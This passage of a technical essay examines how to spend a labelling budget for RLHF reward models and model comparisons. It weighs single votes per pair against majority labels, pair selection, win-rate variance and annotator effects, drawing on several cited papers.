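The funny style wins both of its comparisons. But if all three comparisons are equally common, training on the votes gives rewards of about 1.33 for sad, 0.89 for funny and 0 for cryptic. The model predicts that only 39% of people prefer funny to sad, although 55% do. More votes don't fix this, because no set of three rewards matches all three preference shares.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains this with results from voting theory. Training on all the votes ranks responses by their Borda count, the sum of their vote shares against each alternative, which is 1.40 for sad and 1.10 for funny. If every comparison has a majority label instead, training ranks responses by the number of comparisons they win, so a response that beats every other one (a Condorcet winner) always comes first.

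This requires labels that reliably match the population's majority preference. In the poem example, majority labels from m votes rank the funny style first only if more than two thirds of the labels favour it against each rival. At p = 0.55, reaching that share takes 19 votes per comparison, so the three to five votes in most collections would not be enough.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that a reward model finds the Condorcet winner when each comparison has a single annotator, and they offer this as an explanation for why training on human feedback works in practice. But their theorem concerns the winner among the recorded votes. With one independent vote per comparison on a prompt, the funny poem wins both of its comparisons only 30% of the time. If the model pools thousands of such prompts, the single votes reproduce the population's shares, and the sad style comes first again.

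Cheng and Duchi (2025) prove a more general result in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*. Even if a model can pick the majority's choice for every example, training it on single labels can produce almost completely wrong weights, however much data it has. Training on majority labels approaches the right choices as the number of votes per example grows. In one simulation with three classes and a wrong link function, they kept the total at 640,000 labels and varied the number per example from one (640,000 examples) to 1,024 (625 examples). They report that the fitted rule approached the correct one as the number of labels per example increased.

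These results depend on very large numbers of votes, as Cheng and Duchi acknowledge. Making the reward model flexible enough to fit the vote shares may be a cheaper fix than buying hundreds of votes per pair.

#### What happens to the minority

The funny style is also not obviously the one that should win. The votes in the example could come from a population where 55% of people like funny poems best and 45% like them least, while at most 5% like sad poems least. Majority labels would favour the style that most people want, while vote shares would favour the one that few people dislike. Developers can't use statistics to decide which of these to aim for.

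Majority labels discard the choices of annotators in the minority, who made up between 16% and 37% of annotators on average in the three human-labelled collections that Halpern and colleagues used. The average majority share was 63% for MultiPref, 74% for HelpSteer2 and 84% for summaries of Reddit posts. Xiao and colleagues, who recommend majority labels for finding a winner, raise the same concern. If three voters in five prefer one response, a model that always produces it ignores the other two. They suggest that the model could instead produce the preferred response 60% of the time and the other response 40% of the time.

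Halpern and colleagues instead train several reward models so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In their tests, two to four models usually matched the vote shares better than any single model could if it always picked one winner per pair. This method requires the vote shares as training data, and they can't be recovered from majority labels.

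Few published experiments compare training a reward model on all votes with training it on majority labels, or compare collecting more pairs with collecting more votes per pair, at a fixed labelling cost. Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on three classification datasets, two real and one large and semi-synthetic. Training on all the labels gave better calibrated probabilities and fewer errors than training on the majority. Until somebody runs the same test on reward models, the sensible default is to train on the vote shares and store every vote, because the votes can't be recovered from majority labels.

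### Choosing which pairs to label

A buyer who decides on one vote per pair still has to choose which pairs to label. Generating responses is usually much cheaper than labelling them, so Han and colleagues propose generating many responses to each prompt and sending only the most informative pairs to annotators. Eight responses, for example, give 28 possible pairs.

They study Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the chat model on votes without a separate reward model. They prove that the choice of pairs affects the final model's quality through a single information matrix, and choose pairs to keep the resulting loss of quality small. Their method chooses all the pairs before anyone votes, which suits companies that send out work in large batches. In experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's collection of conversations, it needed fewer labels than common ways of selecting pairs.

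The information matrix contains both p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2, and zzᵀ, which is close to zero when two responses are nearly identical. Many methods select pairs only because the current model predicts a p near one half, so they can pick nearly identical responses, whose votes provide almost no information. For the weight of a single feature, the information in a vote is proportional to x²p(1 − p), where x is the reward difference. This is largest when x is about 2.4 and p is about 0.92. Such a vote provides nearly twice as much information as one on the example pair, and 11 times as much as one on a pair with p = 0.6.

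Close pairs are more useful for ranking a fixed set of items. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with hidden values and tested several ways of pairing them. Their best method works like a chess tournament, using the results of each round to choose the next pairs by p(1 − p). It finished after fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the usual method of random pairs and a Bradley–Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to do better. However, the simulation only ranked items that had already been compared, and a reward model has to score new responses. Each round of the tournament also can't start until the votes from the previous round are in.

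Another option is to look for pairs like those the reward model gets wrong. The Skywork team compared its model's predictions with the human labels in the gold set, then searched for unlabelled pairs similar to each gold pair. The search returned eight pairs if the model gave the human-preferred response a probability of one half or less, and fewer if the probability was higher, for example two at 0.75. Language models then labelled the new pairs, and the team repeated the process eight times.

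Selecting uncertain examples doesn't always help. Mallen and Belrose used their accurate labels on the questions their model was least sure about. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget equivalent to 257 accurate labels, but didn't raise it at 1,025.

Some theory seems to favour clear pairs instead. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) study how much reward is lost by always choosing the response that an estimated reward model scores highest. Their bound on this loss is proportional to the model's squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α), where α is between 0 and 1 and is larger when fewer prompts have a close contest for the best response. Without any assumption about clear preferences, the power is 1/3, so halving the bound requires reducing the squared error to an eighth of its value. The required reduction is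 to a quarter at α = 0.5 and approaches a half as α approaches 1.

Clear preferences help here because a small error in the rewards rarely changes which response ranks first. A buyer can't get this benefit by removing close pairs from the training data, because it depends on the prompts and responses the model will face. If users' prompts often lead to responses that are close in preference, the reward model still has to rank them, and training without close pairs may have taught it less about the features that determine the ranking.

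## Testing models: more items or more votes per item

To compare two finished models, a team can show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from each model. The usual summary is the win rate W, the chance that a random voter prefers the first model's response to a random prompt. It is the average of p over all the prompts the team cares about. With 5,000 votes, the team could collect one vote on each of 5,000 pairs or five on each of 1,000. One vote per pair gives the more precise win rate, unless the pairs themselves are expensive. Some other measures of model quality need many votes per pair.

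### The variance of a win rate

Suppose p varies between pairs with variance s², and let v be the average of p(1 − p). The vote share on a random pair differs from the win rate for two reasons. The pair's own p differs from the average, which contributes a variance of s². The m votes on the pair also differ from its p by chance, which contributes v/m on average. By the law of total variance, we can add the two. Averaging over N randomly chosen pairs then divides the sum by N:

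variance of the estimated win rate = (s² + v/m) / N

If the team has B votes in total, N is B/m and the variance becomes (m s² + v)/B. This grows with m unless every pair has the same p, so m = 1 is best.

With one vote per pair, s² + v equals W(1 − W), because a single vote on a random pair is a Bernoulli draw with mean W. So the team can plan with the formulas for a single pair, using W in place of p, and doesn't need to know how much p varies.

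Suppose the win rate W is 0.6 and p has a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs, so s² is 0.04 and v is 0.20. With 5,000 votes, the standard error of the win rate is 0.0069 with one vote per pair and 0.0089 with five. A team that collects five votes per pair therefore needs 67% more votes in total to reach the same precision.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula for tests in which a model answers each question several times. If the number of questions is fixed, extra answers help until v/m is small compared with s². In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. A second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. In our example, the limit is five sixths, and five votes per pair cut the variance by two thirds.

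### When each pair has its own cost

Suppose preparing a pair costs c₀ and each vote costs c₁. The total cost is C = N(c₀ + m c₁), so for a given C the variance is

(s² + v/m)(c₀ + m c₁) / C

If we multiply out the brackets, only two terms depend on m. One is s²c₁m, which grows with m, and the other is vc₀/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √(v c₀ / (s² c₁))

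If a pair costs as much as four votes, our example gives √20, or about 4.5. The table shows the number of pairs needed to estimate the win rate to within 0.03 at 95% confidence, and the total cost as a multiple of the cost of one vote.

| Votes per pair m | Pairs N | Votes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,025 | 1,025 | 5,125 |
| 4 | 385 | 1,540 | 3,080 |
| 5 | 342 | 1,710 | 3,078 |
| 10 | 257 | 2,570 | 3,598 |
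| 20 | 214 | 4,280 | 5,136 |

Using four or five votes per pair costs the same, apart from rounding. Using ten costs only 17% more than using five, so the team doesn't need to know s² and v accurately. As in training, one vote per pair is enough when pairs cost almost nothing to prepare.

A small trial with two votes per pair is enough to estimate s² and v. Two independent votes on a pair disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so v is half the average disagreement rate. If the votes disagree on 40% of pairs and the win rate is 0.6, v is 0.20 and s² is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.20 = 0.04. If a collection has a published kappa, s² is roughly kappa/4 when the models are evenly matched. This gives about 0.07 for MultiPref and 0.10 for HelpSteer2. With these values and c₀ = 4c₁, the best number of votes per pair is about three.

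*Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of explanations of what individual neurons in a network respond to, involved a similar choice. Crowdworkers rated 15 inputs for $0.06. After testing different splits, the researchers chose two ratings on each of 90 inputs, which cost $0.72 per explanation. They combined each input's ratings before scoring the explanation, so the formula for a simple average doesn't apply exactly, but they too spent most of the money on more inputs.

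### Calculating the standard error

A team with several votes per pair can easily understate its uncertainty by treating all the votes as independent draws with mean W. In our example with five votes per pair, the variance is 0.08/N, but pooling the votes gives 0.24/(5N), or 0.048/N. The resulting standard error is 23% too small. With 20 votes per pair, it is less than half what it should be. The simplest correct way to calculate the standard error is to take each pair's vote share and divide the standard deviation of those shares by √N.

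This still assumes that the prompts are independent. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for questions that shared a passage made the standard error about three times as large. The standard error of a win rate would also grow if many of the prompts were about the same document.

Teams also compare several models by their win rates against one common opponent. Using the same prompts for every model makes these comparisons more precise, because a prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the others, so part of the error cancels. If two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, using the same prompts halves the variance of the difference. (Miller gives a reduction of a third in this variance, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the paper's own formula gives 1/12 instead of 1/9.) *Dynamically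 Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) also recommends using the same prompts, even for methods that spend more of the budget on the better models.

### Finding the better of two reward models

Reward models need a different test, one that measures how often the response a model picks from a pair is the one most people prefer. Many test sets use the majority of several votes as the correct answer. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that this wastes votes if the aim is to find the more accurate of two models. Their theorem covers any classifier that chooses between two labels, and they name reward modelling as an important case.

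In this setup, the correct label for a pair is the one most of the population would choose. A team comparing two models has B votes and collects m votes, where m is odd, on each of B/m random pairs. It labels each pair with the majority choice and picks the model that matches more of these labels. One model is more accurate than the other by d.

Pairs on which the two models agree don't affect the comparison. On the others, we score +1 if the label agrees with the better model and −1 if it agrees with the worse one. The team picks the better model if the total is positive.

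In the simplest case, every pair has the same gap Δ, and the errors of the models and annotators are independent. With one vote per pair, the label is right with probability 1/2 + Δ, and the average score is 2Δd. Taking the majority of three votes makes the label right more often and multiplies the average score by 1.5 − 2Δ². At the example pair's gap of 0.25, the average rises from 0.50d to 0.69d.

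For scores between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's bound on the chance of a total of zero or less is e^(−N × average²/2). Three votes per pair multiply the squared average by (1.5 − 2Δ²)², which is at most 2.25, but divide N by 3. N × average² is therefore always larger with single votes, which makes the bound on the error smaller. Dorner and Hardt extend the argument to every larger m.

This doesn't yet prove that single votes are better. Hoeffding's inequality only gives upper limits on the two error probabilities, and the true error could be far below one limit and close to the other. To compare the errors themselves, Dorner and Hardt use Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact exponential rate at which the error shrinks as N grows. If x and y are the probabilities of scoring +1 and −1 on a pair, each further pair eventually multiplies the error by about

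1 − (√x − √y)²

Suppose the models are 85% and 75% accurate and Δ is 0.25. With one vote per pair, x is 0.1875 and y is 0.1375, so each pair multiplies the error by 0.9961. Three such pairs multiply it by 0.988, while one pair with three votes multiplies it by 0.993. By the main theorem, single votes have the faster rate for every m above 1, so they are better whenever the budget is large enough.

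Cramér's theorem also gives an upper bound on the error at every N, which is much tighter than Hoeffding's. With 1,500 single votes on the same two models, Cramér's bound is 0.3% and Hoeffding's is 15%. By the union bound, the team can pick the best of 17 models with at most a 5% chance of error, if the best is 85% accurate and the others are at most 75% accurate. Hoeffding's bound is too loose to guarantee a 5% limit even for two models.

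Even Cramér's bound is conservative. Under the normal approximation, the chance of failing to identify the better model is about 0.04% with one vote on each of 1,500 pairs, 0.4% with three votes on each of 500 pairs, and 0.9% with five votes on each of 300 pairs.

The theorem doesn't give a minimum budget, so Dorner and Hardt checked smaller budgets by calculating the probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings. These covered up to 11 votes per item, 1 to 1,001 items, and values from 0.50 to 0.99 for five probabilities that describe the accuracy of the models and the labels. Single votes were never worse when the theorem's assumptions held, except for differences of around 10⁻¹², which were probably rounding errors. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for every budget, but nobody has proved it.

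### What the theorem assumes

The theorem allows the models' errors to be correlated with each other and with the annotators' errors, under two conditions. The first is that, among pairs on which the models disagree, votes match the majority preference at least as often where the better model is right as where the worse one is. Training the worse model on part of the test set could break this condition, because that model may have learned the errors in the labels.

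Repeated votes improve the labels less when the gap varies between pairs than when every pair has the average gap. The second condition is that this loss does not fall mainly on pairs where the worse model is right.

The first condition can also fail without contamination. Suppose two reward models disagree on 18% of pairs. On 12% of pairs, model A matches the majority, but people are split 55 to 45. On the other 6%, model B matches the majority, and people are split 90 to 10. Model A is therefore 6 percentage points more accurate at predicting the majority preference. But with single votes, B comes out 3.6 points ahead, and adding pairs only makes that result more certain. Majority labels need nearly 50 votes per pair to put A ahead.

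Still, B may be the model the team wants. Collecting one vote per pair measures the share of people who agree with a model's choices, and that share is higher for B. The team should decide whether it cares about this share or about matching the majority before it chooses how many votes to collect per pair.

Dorner and Hardt also exclude cases where new items are expensive or where the team needs a model's actual accuracy. Scoring against single votes shrinks the measured difference between models. If annotators match the majority 75% of the time and make errors independently of the models, models with accuracies of 85% and 75% score 67.5% and 62.5%, so the order is correct but both figures are too low.

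The theorem doesn't cover more than two labels or plans that adapt to the votes, such as collecting a third vote only when the first two disagree. Dorner and Hardt suggest that adaptive plans could be more competitive. For the example pair, the third-vote plan takes 2.375 votes on average instead of three, and its labels are as accurate as three-vote majorities. But that accuracy raises the squared average score only by a factor of 1.89, which is less than 2.375, so single votes are still better by the Hoeffding comparison.

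### Matching the whole split of opinion

Several simulation studies reach the opposite conclusion and recommend dozens of votes per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted probability distributions to existing human ratings and simulated new ones from them. Their main results use the Stanford Toxicity collection (107,620 online comments) and MultiDomain Agreement (3,057 tweets in its test set). Both have only five ratings per item, so the researchers had to assume how a larger set of ratings would be distributed.

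One study simulated a perfect model, whose responses followed the same distribution as the human ratings, and a second model with a controlled amount of distortion. It then examined how many items and responses per item a test needed to find the difference significant at the 5% level.

The better choice depended on the metric used to compare the models. Spending a fixed budget on as many as 100 responses per item could give more significant results than spreading it over more items for two metrics. One was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response to an item and the mean human rating, and the other compared the whole distributions of responses. With 1,000 items, comparing models by mean absolute error took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. More items worked better when the metric was the share of items on which one model came closer to the human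 mean. Small changes in the means rarely change which model is closer, so extra responses add little.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the method to categorical ratings. They compared two metrics, accuracy against the most common human label and total variation, which for two options is the absolute difference between a model's share of votes and the human share. The table gives the smallest total budget they tested that produced a significant result, and the number of responses per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

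| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, online comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES, chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code, offensive language | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, whose point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two responses per item were best on four of the five datasets, which fits Dorner and Hardt's theorem. The exception has 12 possible labels, and the theorem covers only binary labels. In the Google Research article *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) attribute the pattern to the team's goal. They recommend more items for matching the majority and more raters per item, often over ten, for capturing the range of opinion.

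That explains much of the conflict, but the choice of score matters too. Suppose one reward model gives the example pair its true p of 0.75 and another gives it a p of 1. Measured against single votes, the average absolute error is 0.375 for the first model and 0.25 for the second, so the less accurate model scores better. Measured against the share of 20 votes, the average error is about 0.08 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. Scoring models by absolute error therefore requires many votes per pair.

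Squared error doesn't have this problem, because noise in the votes adds the same amount to every model's expected error, as it does in training. Against single votes, the average squared error is 0.1875 for the correct model and 0.25 for the overconfident one. The difference between two models' squared errors changes linearly with the vote, so the variance argument for win rates also applies, and one vote per pair is best when pairs are free. The same is true of the training loss. If reward models output probabilities, a team can therefore test how well they predict the split of opinion without buying many votes on any pair.

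The simulated models produced only sampled responses, not probabilities, which *Forest vs Tree* lists as a limitation. Each model also gave as many responses per item as the human raters did, so some of the benefit of extra responses comes from measuring the models more precisely. A real team could do that cheaply by sampling the models more times.

The best budgets for total variation also use very few items. On Toxicity, 1,000 responses at 120 per item cover about eight comments, and the last row of the table corresponds to a single tweet. This can work in the simulation because the better model is perfect on every item, so the other model can't be truly better on any of them. Real models each do better on some items, so a test on eight comments would depend heavily on which eight the team drew. The researchers have not checked their recommendations against newly collected data, which they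 say would exceed their lab's budget.

Their confidence intervals for the difference in total variation were also narrowest with one to ten responses per item, far fewer than the numbers that gave the clearest significance tests.

A team that needs the vote share on each item still has to collect many votes per item, unless a model can predict the share from votes on other items.

### Annotators who vote on many pairs

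All these calculations treat votes on different pairs as independent, but one annotator usually votes on many pairs. If that person likes a model's friendly tone, their votes will favour that model across pairs, and adding more pairs won't average this out.

Let u² be the variance between annotators in how often they prefer the first model. If the same m annotators vote on all N pairs, the variance of the win rate becomes

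s²/N + u²/m + (v − u²)/(Nm)

The middle term doesn't shrink as N grows. Suppose u is 0.1, meaning people's personal win rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points. With 1,000 pairs and five votes on each, the standard error is 0.009 if every vote comes from a different person. If the same five people vote on every pair, it is 0.046, about five times as large. If 100 people give 50 votes each, it is 0.013.

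Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using three collections of ratings that identify their annotators. They resampled the real ratings instead of fitting a distribution to them. One version drew annotators independently for each item, while the others kept each annotator's ratings together. They used eight scores, including accuracy, mean absolute error and several measures of the difference between two distributions.

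In the Toxicity collection, the same people rated each batch of 20 comments. Accounting for who gave each rating raised the smallest tested budget with a significant difference in accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500. For mean absolute error, it rose from 500 to 1,000. In DICES, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the same adjustment raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045 (a smaller p-value means stronger evidence of a difference). When the models differed less, the adjusted analysis found no significant difference in accuracy even at the largest budget of 50,000 ratings, while 25,000 were enough without the adjustment.

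The best number of responses per item also rose. For mean absolute error, it went from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on Toxicity. Pandita and colleagues therefore advise developers of test sets to consider more annotators per item.

But in the DICES simulations, the same people rate every item, so the only way to include more people is to collect more ratings per item. A team that can assign different annotators to different pairs can instead keep one vote per pair and limit how many pairs each person judges. In our example, one vote on each of 5,000 pairs from 100 people gives a standard error of 0.012, slightly below the 0.013 from five votes on each of 1,000 pairs. With 500 people giving ten votes each, the standard error falls to 0.008.
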